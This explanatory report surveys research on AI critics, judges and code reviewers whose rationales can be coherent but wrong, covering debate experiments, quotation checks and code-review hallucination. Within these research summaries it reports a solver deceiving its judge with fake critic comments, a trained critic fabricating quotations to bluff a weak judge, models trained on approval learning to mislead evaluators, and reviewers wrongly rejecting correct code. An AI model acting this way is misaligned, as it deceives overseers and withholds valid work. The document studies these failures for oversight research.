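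Current models often reason at length before they answer, which should reduce the harm from a hasty verdict, but they can also settle on a wrong answer while reasoning. In an example from *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b moved from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", which was wrong, without any new information. With more reasoning, wrong answers tended to appear earlier and more often in the model's text, frequently alongside fabricated details.

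*Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) examined 484 wrong answers to mathematics problems by four models. In 89% of them, the model had built on an early mistake instead of correcting it. The share was lower for the largest model, GPT-OSS-120B (80%), than for the smallest, Qwen3-4B (93%). These are shares of wrong answers, so they don't show how often the models made such mistakes overall.

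### Coherent rationales for wrong verdicts

These studies concern models that answer questions. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested in *PRIMEAPE* whether critics also write convincing reasons for wrong verdicts. Their collection has 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. For each pair, a human annotator chose the better answer or declared a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and wrote a reason for each choice. Twelve critics then did the same.

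A small language model compared the critics' rationales with the human ones. It estimates whether one text implies or contradicts another. Mikhailov and colleagues used it in two ways:

- To measure coverage, they averaged the estimated probability that the critic's rationale implied each sentence of the human one.
- To find the verdict that a rationale supported, they tested whether it implied that answer A was better, that B was better, or that they were equally good.

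Coverage was 36% to 39% when the critic agreed with the human verdict and 21% to 23% when it disagreed. As expected, critics with wrong verdicts gave reasons that differed more from the human ones, but about two-thirds of their rationales still implied the verdict they had given.

The comparison model often misread the critics' rationales, so people also read 390 of them for three of the researchers' language groups (English, Norwegian and Urdu). Without seeing the question or the answers, the readers had to work out from each rationale which answer the critic preferred, or choose "Can't tell".

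When the critic's verdict was wrong, the readers inferred that wrong verdict from 87% of the rationales and the right one from only 2%. Most of the rest were unclear. When the verdict was right, they inferred it from 85%. They found reasoning that contradicted the critic's stated conclusion in only 1.8% of cases.

A coherent rationale is no evidence of a correct verdict, because wrong verdicts come with one about as often as right verdicts do (87% and 85%). Suppose that 70 of a critic's 100 verdicts are right. At these rates, readers would find a clear argument for the verdict in about 59 of the 70 right cases and 26 of the 30 wrong ones. If they trusted only those 85 verdicts, about 70% would be right, the same share as among all 100.

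The rationales did more than restate the verdict. The researchers deleted every sentence containing words such as "better", "preferred" or "equally" and ran the comparison model again. The remaining text in rationales for wrong verdicts still implied the critic's choice 59% of the time and the human choice 22.5% of the time.

The critics had to write each rationale before the verdict, so the order of the output can't be the whole explanation. But asking for reasons first doesn't guarantee that a critic will weigh them before it decides, and it can still state its verdict in the first sentence of the rationale. In one comparison of two answers that list the selling points of an online survey tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rationale begins "Response B is better because", and everything after that supports B.

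The same example shows a limit of the study. Gemini preferred B because A listed general benefits of online software rather than true selling points, while the annotator preferred A because it was richer and more detailed. Both reasons are sensible. The study counts a verdict as wrong if it disagrees with the label of a single annotator, which a second person had reviewed. Nobody checked the facts in the critics' rationales, so the study can't count fabricated details. It can't detect unfaithful reasons either, because it tests whether a rationale supports the verdict, not whether the rationale led to the verdict.

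Asking several critics helps less than one might expect, because they often make the same mistakes. When one of the five best critics was wrong about a comparison, another was also wrong about it 69% of the time. On 8.9% of all comparisons, all five agreed on a verdict that the human had rejected, so a reader could see five coherent rationales for the same wrong verdict.

A model that checks for plausibility can be misled too. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested critics that can read images as well as text by adding a plausible explanation to a wrong answer while keeping the image, question and answer the same. In one case, this changed the critic's verdict on the answer from definitely incorrect to definitely correct. A critique is also a claim with an explanation, so a second model that checks it may be misled in the same way unless it compares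 the explanation with the work being critiqued.

### The same summaries under different labels

Tapwal and colleagues tested for the other failure by changing a label while keeping the text the same. A critic read a document and two summaries of it, chose the better summary or declared a tie, and explained its choice in two to four sentences. In most tests, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one judged 94 of them to be ties while the other judged 92.

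The summaries appeared in four main versions:

- without labels;
- with summary 1 labelled as the work of a language model and summary 2 as the work of an older program that copies sentences from the document;
- with these two labels swapped;
- with a badge that looked credible but carried no information.

The paper calls the second version "true labels", although a language model wrote both summaries in these pairs. The table shows how often, in 1,000 comparisons, each critic preferred summary 1. The critics never chose a tie, so they preferred summary 2 in the rest.

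| Critic | No labels | "True" labels | Swapped labels | Empty badge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

The critics were split almost evenly without labels, but three of them preferred summary 1 every time when the summaries were labeled. The texts hadn't changed, so the labels must have caused the shift, and an explanation that mentioned only the quality of the summaries would have been unfaithful.

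The experiment shows that labels changed the verdicts, but not that the critics believed the labels. When the labels were swapped, all five critics still preferred summary 1 more often than they had without labels. If they had simply trusted the language-model label, their preference would have moved to summary 2. The paper's main text describes this result as little influence from the misleading labels, while its appendix describes it as strong influence. The critics may have tended to choose whichever summary was called "1" once any label appeared, which would fit every result in the table except Qwen2.5-7B's response to the badge.

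In a further test, the critics judged the summaries with swapped labels, then judged them again after seeing the "true" labels. They changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases. Some verdicts may have changed only because the critics had to judge again, since the test had no control in which the labels stayed the same.

### How the explanations changed

Tapwal and colleagues also compared explanations in cases where the swapped labels had not changed the verdict. They converted each explanation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated

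(1 − cosine similarity) / 2.

The result is 0 for explanations with the same meaning, about 0.5 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites. They report values of 0.75 to 0.81 and conclude that the critics rewrote their explanations substantially. By this formula, however, the explanations would be less similar than two unrelated texts. That is hardly possible for two comments on the same summaries, so the formula or the figures are probably wrong.

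Another measure tested whether an explanation's wording was closer to the favoured label than to the other. This was true of about 43% of Mistral-7B's explanations and at most about 10% of those by Gemma, Qwen and Zephyr. These figures are little evidence that explanations generally followed the labels.

The results from a padding test are more plausible. When the researchers lengthened one summary with fluent but redundant text, 4% to 11% of verdicts moved towards the longer summary. Where the verdict stayed the same, the explanations differed by 0.14 to 0.18 on the scale from 0 to 1. The researchers worry that a critic may reward length and then describe it as "detail". If the added text only repeats what is already there, that description is also false, so the explanation would fail in both ways.

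But the researchers measured only how similar the explanations were, and did not check them against the summaries. So although their experiment can detect a verdict that depends on something other than the text, it can't show how often the critics justified such a verdict with a fabricated detail.

### Recording the evidence before the verdict

Tapwal and colleagues tested a remedy that they call Proof-Before-Preference:

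1. The critic writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. It has to quote or point to the passage behind each note, and may not give a verdict yet.
2. The notes are then fixed. The critic scores each summary from 0 to 5 on the four criteria, using only the notes.
3. The scores determine the verdict, and the critic justifies it in a sentence that refers to the notes.

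With this method and without labels, the critics called 824 to 937 of the 1,000 pairs a tie. Adding labels or a badge changed each critic's number of ties by at most 14. The remaining verdicts were split almost evenly between the two summaries. When the researchers replaced swapped labels with the "true" ones, the critics changed only 5% to 22% of their verdicts.

A second prompt did not have this effect. It told the critics to evaluate the same four criteria but not to record evidence, and its answer format still put the verdict before the explanation. The critics called 710 to 840 pairs a tie without labels but only 76 to 215 with the "true" labels, when they mostly chose summary 1. The number of cases in which Mistral-7B preferred summary 1 rose from 206 to 920.

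Recording evidence first therefore made verdicts much less sensitive to labels, at least in these five small models. The paper gives no margins of error and covers only summaries. A tie was the right verdict for most pairs, so a method that produces too many ties would do well on these tests. The label tests don't show whether critics that record evidence first would still notice when one summary is clearly better.

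The order alone probably doesn't explain the benefit. Mikhailov and colleagues measured the critics' average agreement with people on a scale from 0 to 100 that gives A, B and ties equal weight. Asking for a rationale before the verdict raised agreement by 1.4 points when the critics judged all five criteria together, but lowered it by 1.5 points when they judged each one separately. The quotations or the separate scoring step may have mattered more.

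As in Huang and Yang's proof checker, the quotations help expose invented passages, but not false notes about real passages. Tapwal and colleagues did not check whether the notes were accurate, so a critic could record a false note in the first step and then base its scores on it.

### Whether the rationale names the planted error

For *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li and colleagues used 2,092 questions on subjects such as medicine, law and mathematics. For each question, GPT-4o took a correct answer and wrote a flawed version with one planted error of four kinds:

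- a plausible but unsupported claim;
- a reversed logical relationship, such as cause and effect;
- a qualified statement turned into an absolute one;
- a missing condition, such as a group of patients who should not take a drug.

Each of the seven critics picked the answer it judged better and gave a short rationale. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not one of the critics, then assessed 100 rationales from each critic, all for correct verdicts. It was shown the planted error and accepted a rationale only if it named that error. It rejected rationales that offered only generic praise of the better answer or named a different error.

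Claude accepted 622 of the 700 rationales. A person checked all 78 rejections and 42 of the acceptances. They agreed with all 42 acceptances but thought that ten of the rejected rationales had identified the error; six of those involved a missing condition. That leaves 68 of 700 cases, or about 10%, in which the verdict was correct but the rationale did not identify the error. The person could see Claude's decisions, which may have made agreement more likely.

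On the hard questions, those that at least one critic had got wrong, the accepted share ranged from 44% for Gemini 2.5 Flash (interval 11% to 78%) to 92% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

The test resembles the measure of spurious correctness in *R-Align*, but it compares rationales with a known error instead of a model-written reference rationale. It detects a fabricated detail only when the critic names an invented error instead of the planted one. A critic that names the planted error and invents a second one still passes. As in *R-Align*, a rationale can also fail without containing anything false, for example if it points out a real mistake that GPT-4o made by accident.

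Naming the planted error is also good but incomplete evidence that the error drove the verdict, because a critic's verdict can also change with the length or order of the answers. In other tests, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o lengthen the flawed answer to about twice its size while keeping its error. GPT-4o-mini then changed 41% of its verdicts, GPT-4o 33% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 6%. When the researchers only reversed the order of the two answers, GPT-4o-mini changed 19% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 3%.

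In those cases, the answer's length or position influenced the verdict, whatever reason the critic gave. A critic can therefore identify the planted error correctly and still prefer the flawed answer when it is longer or comes first.

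## Debates about a text the judge cannot read

In a series of debate experiments, two debaters, either people or models, read a long story and argue for different answers to a question about it. A judge who has not read the story and cannot consult it then picks an answer. If a debater claims that a captain lied to his crew, for example, the judge has no way to look up the passage. Someone who doubts a critique of a program can check the code, and the contractors who reviewed CriticGPT's comments could even run it.

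The set-up isolates the problem of overseers who cannot check a claimed fact. Because the questions have known answers, researchers can measure how often the judge chooses wrongly. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which may be right or wrong, and the judge can ask questions. Someone who reads a single critique of work they can't check is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

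Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used science-fiction stories from QuALITY, a collection of reading questions about long texts. They kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time answered correctly but fewer than half of the readers limited to 45 seconds did. Each debate was between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, so a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

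### What a quotation check catches

Asking the judge to record evidence before the verdict, as in Proof-Before-Preference, would not help here, because the judge has no text to quote from. Khan and colleagues had a program check the debaters' quotations instead:

1. The debater marks the words it is quoting.
2. The program searches the story for exactly these words, ignoring punctuation and capital letters.
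3. It labels the quotation "verified" if it finds them and "unverified" if it doesn't.

The judge sees the labels, with an instruction to trust only verified quotations. The debaters see them too, from the next round on.

In one of the stories, the narrator, Corrigan, meets a man called Gorb who says he comes from an Earth-like planet. Corrigan suspects a swindle: "I wasn't buying it, even if I could appreciate his cleverness intellectually." The table lists invented examples of claims a dishonest debater could make about this passage.

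| Claim | Fault | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Corrigan says, "I had never met a braver man." | Invented quotation | Unverified |
| Corrigan says, "I could appreciate his cleverness." | Selective quotation | Verified |
| Corrigan believes Gorb from the start. | False paraphrase | No check |
| Corrigan says, "I wasn't buying it," so Gorb must have been selling something. | False inference | Verified |

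Only the first claim fails the program's check. The second passes even though it leaves out the half of the sentence that reverses its meaning, and the label "verified" may make it more convincing than if it had not been checked. The program also rejects an honest quotation with one wrong word.

Khan and colleagues tested how much the quotations mattered, using GPT-4-Turbo as both debater and judge. The judge was most accurate when debaters could only quote, less accurate when they could also argue in their own words, and least accurate when they could not quote, because a debater with the wrong answer could then lie more easily. The debaters' own words therefore helped the wrong side more than the right one, even with the check in place.

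Some debaters invented quotations. GPT-4-Turbo did so less often than Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, which may be one reason it won more debates. Model judges sometimes believed quotations labeled as unverified, despite being told not to.

### One adviser or two opponents

In the first of these experiments, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had people who knew a text write one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. Seeing both arguments did not help readers who had not read the full text. The same group added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), but readers who saw the arguments still did about as well as readers who saw none. Neither experiment compared debate with a single adviser.

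Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, found that judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy in which the adviser had an even chance of defending the wrong answer. They also compared human debaters with less skilled AI debaters and found that greater skill made debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate.

Khan and colleagues then replaced the human debaters with GPT-4-Turbo. Debates and consultancies both lasted three rounds, and the single adviser in a consultancy could write twice as much per round as each debater, so the judge read about the same amount in both.

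| Judge | No arguments | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

GPT-4-Turbo was right 92.5% of the time when it could read the full story, so debate recovered most of the accuracy the model lost by not reading the story.

The model judge's 54% accuracy with a single adviser is partly due to its accepting the adviser's answer too readily. In a talk called *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that Khan and colleagues' model judge accepted the adviser's answer about 90% of the time. Together with the 54%, this would mean that the judge was right about 94% of the time when the adviser defended the right answer and about 14% when it defended the wrong one. A more sceptical judge might have narrowed the gap between consultancy and debate.

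Michael's group therefore trained a better-calibrated judge for *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). It trained the debaters by having them debate copies of themselves about stories the judge could not read. According to the talk, debate was still the only method in which stronger debaters made the judge significantly more accurate.

Khan and colleagues had found the same contrast without training. They had each model write several arguments and used the one that another model rated most persuasive. Choosing from more arguments made judges more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies. Models normally argue better for right answers than for wrong ones, so selecting for persuasiveness may have helped the lone adviser in a consultancy most when it was defending a wrong answer.

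The researchers also read all 161 transcripts in which a human judge had chosen wrongly, which made up 22% of the consultancies and 12% of the debates. A mistake could have several causes. In 74% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of the adviser. The adviser often quoted real passages that seemed to support its answer and avoided those that would have refuted it. Only 14% involved a judge going along with an adviser that had no plausible evidence. With invented quotations largely under control, selective quotation became the main problem.

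### Fake references and false credentials

Judges of ordinary answers face a similar problem when an answer cites a study they don't look up. In 2024, Chen and colleagues tested human and model judges with fake references, among other things. According to Tapwal and colleagues, the judges were swayed by signs of authority and attractive formatting, and tended to overlook misinformation.

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) uses a harsher version of this test. A model adds one or two fake citations and academic jargon to a wrong answer without changing its main claim, and rewrites the correct answer in a casual or hesitant style. The test therefore doesn't show whether a judge that switches to the wrong answer responded to the fake citations, the change in style, or both.

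A false label is a simpler case, because the answer itself stays the same. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), researchers labelled two answers as the work of a human, an expert, a language model or an unknown author. When they swapped the "human" and "language model" labels on creative writing, the share of cases in which GPT-4o picked the first text changed by 16 percentage points, and a Gemini model's share changed by 22. On everyday questions, GPT-4o was most biased when one label was "expert". *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports the same order of preference, with experts first, and found that the judges' written reasons almost never mentioned the label.

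Judges can follow a false source even when they have the evidence against it. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether judges notice that a document is out of date when they have both relevant documents and a line from an official-looking record. They caught fewer outdated documents when the line wrongly read "in force", and also when it stated only that no replacement was on record, which was true. A correct but incomplete source can therefore mislead a judge much as selective quotation does.

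The same paper surveys related studies, with mixed results. In one 2026 study, models put too much trust in false legal sources that looked authoritative, and larger models appeared more susceptible. In another, judges often ignored a wrong reference answer. The effect of false support seems to depend on the task and the form the support takes.

### Training on a reader's approval

Training a model on people's approval rewards convincing support, whether or not it is true. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on question answering and programming. After reinforcement learning from human feedback, the models were more convincing to human evaluators but no more correct. Because the reward was an imperfect estimate of quality, the models learned to persuade evaluators even when their answers were wrong.

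For comparison, Wen and colleagues trained models with a reward given only for a correct answer or a program that passed every test. Correctness rose, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading questions, the explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often chose "unsure". The reward did not depend on the explanations, so the models had no incentive to improve them.

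A convincing explanation of a wrong answer leads an overseer to the wrong verdict, while a right answer explained unconvincingly mostly leaves the overseer in doubt. The first result resembles Khan and colleagues' finding that more persuasive advisers made judges less accurate. In both cases, nobody argued for the other side.

### Why an opponent might expose a false detail

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems through debate. It argued that if one debater lies, an equally knowledgeable opponent can point out the lie to a judge who would have missed it. If lies usually lose, training debaters to win should teach them to tell the truth. To expose a fabricated detail, the opponent must meet three conditions.

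The opponent must notice a fabricated detail to challenge it. Two copies of the same model may share a misconception, and even a capable debater can overlook a weak point. When judges chose the wrong answer in Khan and colleagues' debates, the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations in 67% of cases and had not responded adequately to the other side in 26%. Often the debater failed to use a passage in the story that clearly disproved the other side's claim.

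The opponent must also gain by pointing out a fabrication, as happens in a debate, where one side wins if the other loses. A lone adviser has no opponent, and neither does a critic whose critique goes straight to a reader. But an opponent in a debate also gains from any false objection the judge believes.

Finally, the opponent must be able to prove the fabrication to the judge. Quotation checking does this for invented quotations, since the label shows whether the quotation is in the text. A debater can answer a selective quotation by quoting the rest of the passage. False paraphrases are harder to refute, especially when they describe something the story never mentions, because no quotation can show that a passage doesn't exist. In 26% of the debates that judges got wrong, the right answer was difficult to demonstrate with quotations.

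Khan and colleagues accept that their results depend on verified evidence. Without it, a debater could invent a different version of the story in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge would have only one debater's word against the other's. Verified evidence is harder to provide when debates aren't about a single story. The debaters in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had to give a web address for each piece of evidence, and under the rules, they lost points for misrepresenting it. Someone still has to read the page to check that the evidence is accurate.

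Proving a claim false makes no difference if the judge doesn't follow the proof. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* compared judges with and without a critic on programming and logic problems. All the information was visible, and the critic could agree with the proposed answer. The critic clearly improved the judge's verdicts in three of five model pairs but made no significant difference in the other two.

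In those two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, the judge gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one, when it mostly summarised what the critic had written. A false objection would have a good chance of misleading a judge like that, but the critics in this study rarely made one. Most of their mistakes were approvals of wrong answers.

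### A critic that invented quotations

The critics in that study had not been trained to win debates. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained models to do so in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. One copy of a Gemini model solved a mathematics problem, another criticised the solution, and a weaker Gemini model judged whether the final answer was right. The judge voted eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share, so six votes for the solver gave it a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

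Without a critic, the solver learned to deceive the judge by inserting comments into its solutions that appeared to come from the judge or a critic. Such comments appeared in about 90% of solutions after 30% of training, and in nearly all solutions after 60%. The judge's own assessments became shorter and more superficial.

Adding a critic largely prevented this. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held up as training continued, whereas without a critic it peaked at 72.6% and then declined. Training on the true answers, which an overseer would not normally have, gave an accuracy of 77.3%.

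The critic's behavior also changed, from conceding often early in training to conceding rarely later. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but the reward overrode that instruction. With the standard judge, it pointed out steps the solver really had skipped and complained about ambiguous wording in the problems. These objections seldom won it a majority of votes.

The researchers then weakened the judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. The critic now relied mainly on bluffs, routinely fabricating direct quotations or falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem, often in bold type or capitals. It easily swayed the judge. Kenton and colleagues base this description on a partly automated reading of the transcripts and don't say how often the behaviour occurred.

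The judge had both the problem and the solution, so it could have found these inventions by comparing the texts. A search like Khan and colleagues' would have caught an invented quotation immediately. A false quotation can therefore also mislead a judge that can see the text but doesn't check it.

When the solver could reply to the critic, the weakened judge's verdicts stayed more reliable during training, and the solver became nearly as accurate as it had with the standard judge and no rebuttal. In one transcript, the critic urged the judge to examine a derivative closely but didn't name an error in it. The solver replied, correctly, that the calculation was standard and correct, and the judge dismissed the objection. This fits the argument that an opponent exposes false details. But the solver also learned to use capital letters and accusations in its replies, so forceful language may have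 contributed.

The study of programming and logic problems found no benefit from rebuttals. The difference may arise because a solver has more to rebut when the critic has learned to bluff.

In a further test, Kenton and colleagues told the critic to lead the weakened judge to the wrong verdict. The critic made up arithmetic errors and other flaws, the judge believed them, and training did not correct this. Yet the solver's accuracy improved about as much as it did with an ordinary critic. A solver can still learn despite false critiques if the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. For example, if the judge accepted only 50% of right answers but 20% of wrong ones, the solver would still do better by solving the problem correctly. The same critiques would do far more harm to someone who relied on each verdict.

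In early trials without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer, and the critic won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models, critics trained this way will exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. Their own word limits, of up to 150 words, also left the critic less room to explain a real but subtle error.

### Recent debates with human judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) replaced the hidden story with unfamiliar facts about science and technology. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sides of each debate. The side with the wrong answer had to argue consistently from a broader false belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed, so it was defending an alternative history, as Khan and colleagues had feared. The judges had no common text to check it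 against.

Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change. The researchers had chosen the judges so that about half began with the false belief, which made the task harder than if they had merely been ignorant. Still, more than four in ten judges were wrong after hearing both sides, compared with 12% in Khan and colleagues' debates, where a program verified quotations.

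Results for model judges were mixed. Without any attempt to give them a false belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Human judges therefore seem to benefit more reliably from an opponent, perhaps because they knew less about these subjects.

A debater can also mislead a judge without inventing anything. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about detective stories they had not read. One debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both had instructions not to invent facts. In most debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments using one of four techniques: repeating an early impression, using logical fallacies, adding jargon or writing at greater length.

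These changes moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong. The study was too small to show which techniques worked. For example, the estimate for fallacies was 7.1 points, with an interval from −3.9 to 18.0. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that changed the verdict of at least one of six model judges, so ordinary rhetoric would probably have a smaller effect. A quotation check would not have prevented this shift, because the debaters' facts came from the story.

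## Review comments that do not match the code

Most of the debate judges could not consult the disputed text. Programmers can check a review comment against their own code, but each check takes time, and a company's automated reviewer may write tens of thousands of comments a month.

A programmer proposes a change to a company's software by submitting a pull request. Reviewers comment on the "diff", a list of the added and removed lines, before the change joins the main code. In automated review, a model also writes comments, and the programmer acts on or dismisses each one. Trębacz and colleagues have a model review every internal pull request at OpenAI, and Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a similar system that runs on nearly all of the company's pull requests.

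### Comments without support in the change

In *HalluJudge*, Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied Atlassian's AI code reviewer, which more than 4,000 engineers have used and which writes over 40,000 comments a month. In one of their examples, a programmer changed a program so that it no longer waits for the answer when it fetches a user's record. The model warned of SQL injection, an attack that slips database commands into an input, although the change contained no database query.

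In another example, new code called `length()` on the result of a function named `getHeader`. The model recommended calling `isPresent()` on that result, but `isPresent()` works only on a container type called Optional. An Optional has no `length()` method, so the result had to be ordinary text.

Tantithamthavorn and colleagues split each comment into claims. A claim is grounded if the diff fully supports it, and a comment counts as hallucinated if it contains at least one ungrounded claim. This definition covers more than fabrication. The claim about `getHeader` is false, because the diff contradicts it. The diff doesn't support the SQL warning either, but the code that fetches the record lies elsewhere and could conceivably contain an unsafe query. Trębacz and colleagues found that reviewers with access to the whole codebase do much better than those that see only the diff. Some true comments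 from reviewers with that access would count as hallucinated under this definition.

HalluJudge is a model that reads the diff and the comment, without a reference answer, and scores the mismatch from 0 (fully supported) to 4 (unsupported or contradicted). The researchers compared four ways of prompting it:

- Direct assessment asks for the score and a short explanation.
- Few-shot assessment adds five worked examples, one for each score.
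- Multi-step reasoning tells the model to trace each claim to particular lines before it decides.
- Tree of thoughts tells it to argue that the comment is supported, argue that it isn't, match claims to lines, check whether the comment strays beyond the change, and then weigh the results.

Two researchers labelled 143 comments on 97 pull requests, with a third settling disagreements. They found 32 comments (22%) ungrounded. Tree of thoughts with Gemini 3 agreed with them best, with a precision, recall and F1 of 0.85. Here precision and recall measure how well HalluJudge finds ungrounded comments, and F1 combines them:

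F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An F1 score is high only if precision and recall are both high. A checker that flagged all 143 comments would have a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.22, for an F1 of 0.37. Taken at face value, HalluJudge's F1 of 0.85 means that it caught about 27 of the 32 ungrounded comments and wrongly flagged about five others.

HalluJudge's true performance may be lower. For one of the other settings, the paper reports a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.64 and an F1 of 0.67, but the F1 formula gives 0.69 for that precision and recall. The scores may therefore be averages over grounded and ungrounded comments. If so, a recall of 0.85 would mean that HalluJudge classified 85% of comments correctly, while accepting every comment as grounded would get 78% right.

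The paper's summary also pairs the F1 of 0.85 with a cost of $0.009 per check, but that is the cost of direct assessment, which had an F1 of 0.82. Tree of thoughts cost about half a cent more. Both methods cost little compared with a programmer's time. Checking 40,000 comments at $0.009 each would cost about $360. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) reports that people at one company needed about ten minutes to check one warning from a conventional bug-finding program.

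### Why a thumbs-up is weak evidence of truth

Atlassian's programmers can give a comment a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Of 2,000 comments, 557 received a reaction, and 370 of those (66%) got a thumbs-up. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues report that HalluJudge's judgements agreed with these preferences 67% of the time. This figure is the average of two shares for direct assessment with Gemini 3:

- 69% of the comments that HalluJudge passed had a thumbs-up.
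- HalluJudge passed 65% of the comments that had a thumbs-up.

The first share is barely above the 66% for all rated comments. These figures imply that about 62% of the comments HalluJudge flagged as ungrounded also had a thumbs-up, so programmers liked flagged comments almost as often as the others.

Either HalluJudge was often wrong about these comments, or programmers often approved of ungrounded ones, and the data can't show which. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues acknowledge that programmers may react out of politeness or personal taste.

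Anthropic asks users of its code reviewer to give a thumbs-down if a finding is "wrong or noisy", and uses the reactions to tune the reviewer. That should discourage false comments that programmers notice. But a thumbs-down doesn't distinguish false comments from trivial ones, and a convincing made-up comment can earn a thumbs-up, as in Wen and colleagues' experiments on training with human approval. *CR-Bench* (2026), a test of code reviewers, also groups incorrect, irrelevant and unusable comments together as "noise".

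### Correct code that models reject

A comment can also describe the changed lines accurately but misstate what they should do. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models a written requirement and a short Python program, and asked whether the program met the requirement. The models could not run the code. The study used more than 700 tasks from three collections, and each task had a correct and a buggy program.

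The first of three prompts asked only for a yes-or-no verdict, the second also asked for an explanation after the verdict, and the third also asked for a corrected program. The table shows how often each model rejected correct programs from HumanEval, a collection of 164 tasks.

| Model | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
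| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |

Asking for an explanation alone had mixed effects on how often models rejected correct programs. Asking for a fix as well raised that rate above its level with the verdict-only prompt for every model in all three collections. GPT-4o also accepted fewer buggy programs, but this gain was small compared with the increase in correct programs it rejected. On MBPP, the largest collection, it accepted 19 buggy programs with the shortest prompt and almost none with the longest, while the number of correct programs it rejected rose from 184 to 451.

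The models wrote their explanations after the verdict, so the request for an explanation must have caused the extra rejections. The longest prompt asked for an explanation and a fix only if the answer was no, which may have suggested that the program had a fault. OpenAI's 2022 experiments had a similar problem, because the researchers told the model that a flaw existed before asking for a critique.

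Jin and Chen classified the reasons given in 4,190 wrongful rejections. In 48.2%, the model claimed an error in the program's logic, and in 13.2% an error at a boundary, such as stopping one step early. These claims are fabricated details if the program doesn't contain the error. In another 14.1%, the model added a requirement that wasn't in the task, and in 11.7% it misread the task. Complaints about style and speed were rare.

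Sometimes a model's explanation contradicted its verdict. GPT-4o, used as the checker, found 61 such contradictions in its own answers and 147 in Gemini's. Jin and Chen give counts rather than rates, but with over 1,400 programs and two prompts that asked for explanations, these are roughly 2% and 5% of answers. In 93% of its contradictions, GPT-4o rejected a program that its explanation described as correct. Gemini mostly accepted a program and then described a fault in it.

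Models also gave unreliable reasons when they correctly rejected code, though the study probably exaggerates how unreliable. The stated reason matched the recorded bug type in 38% to 75% of cases, depending on the model and collection. In the paper's example, a digit counter stops when a number reaches 12 instead of 0. The model pointed out this exact condition, but its answer counted as a mismatch because it called the problem missing logic rather than a wrong value.

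### Newer models and the order of the answer

That study did not test the strongest models of 2026. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models, including several newer ones, on 114 pairs of correct and buggy hardware designs. Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 1.8% of the correct designs, while GPT-4.1 rejected 58.8%. Eleven of the 12 models missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, so false alarms were the main problem for most of them.

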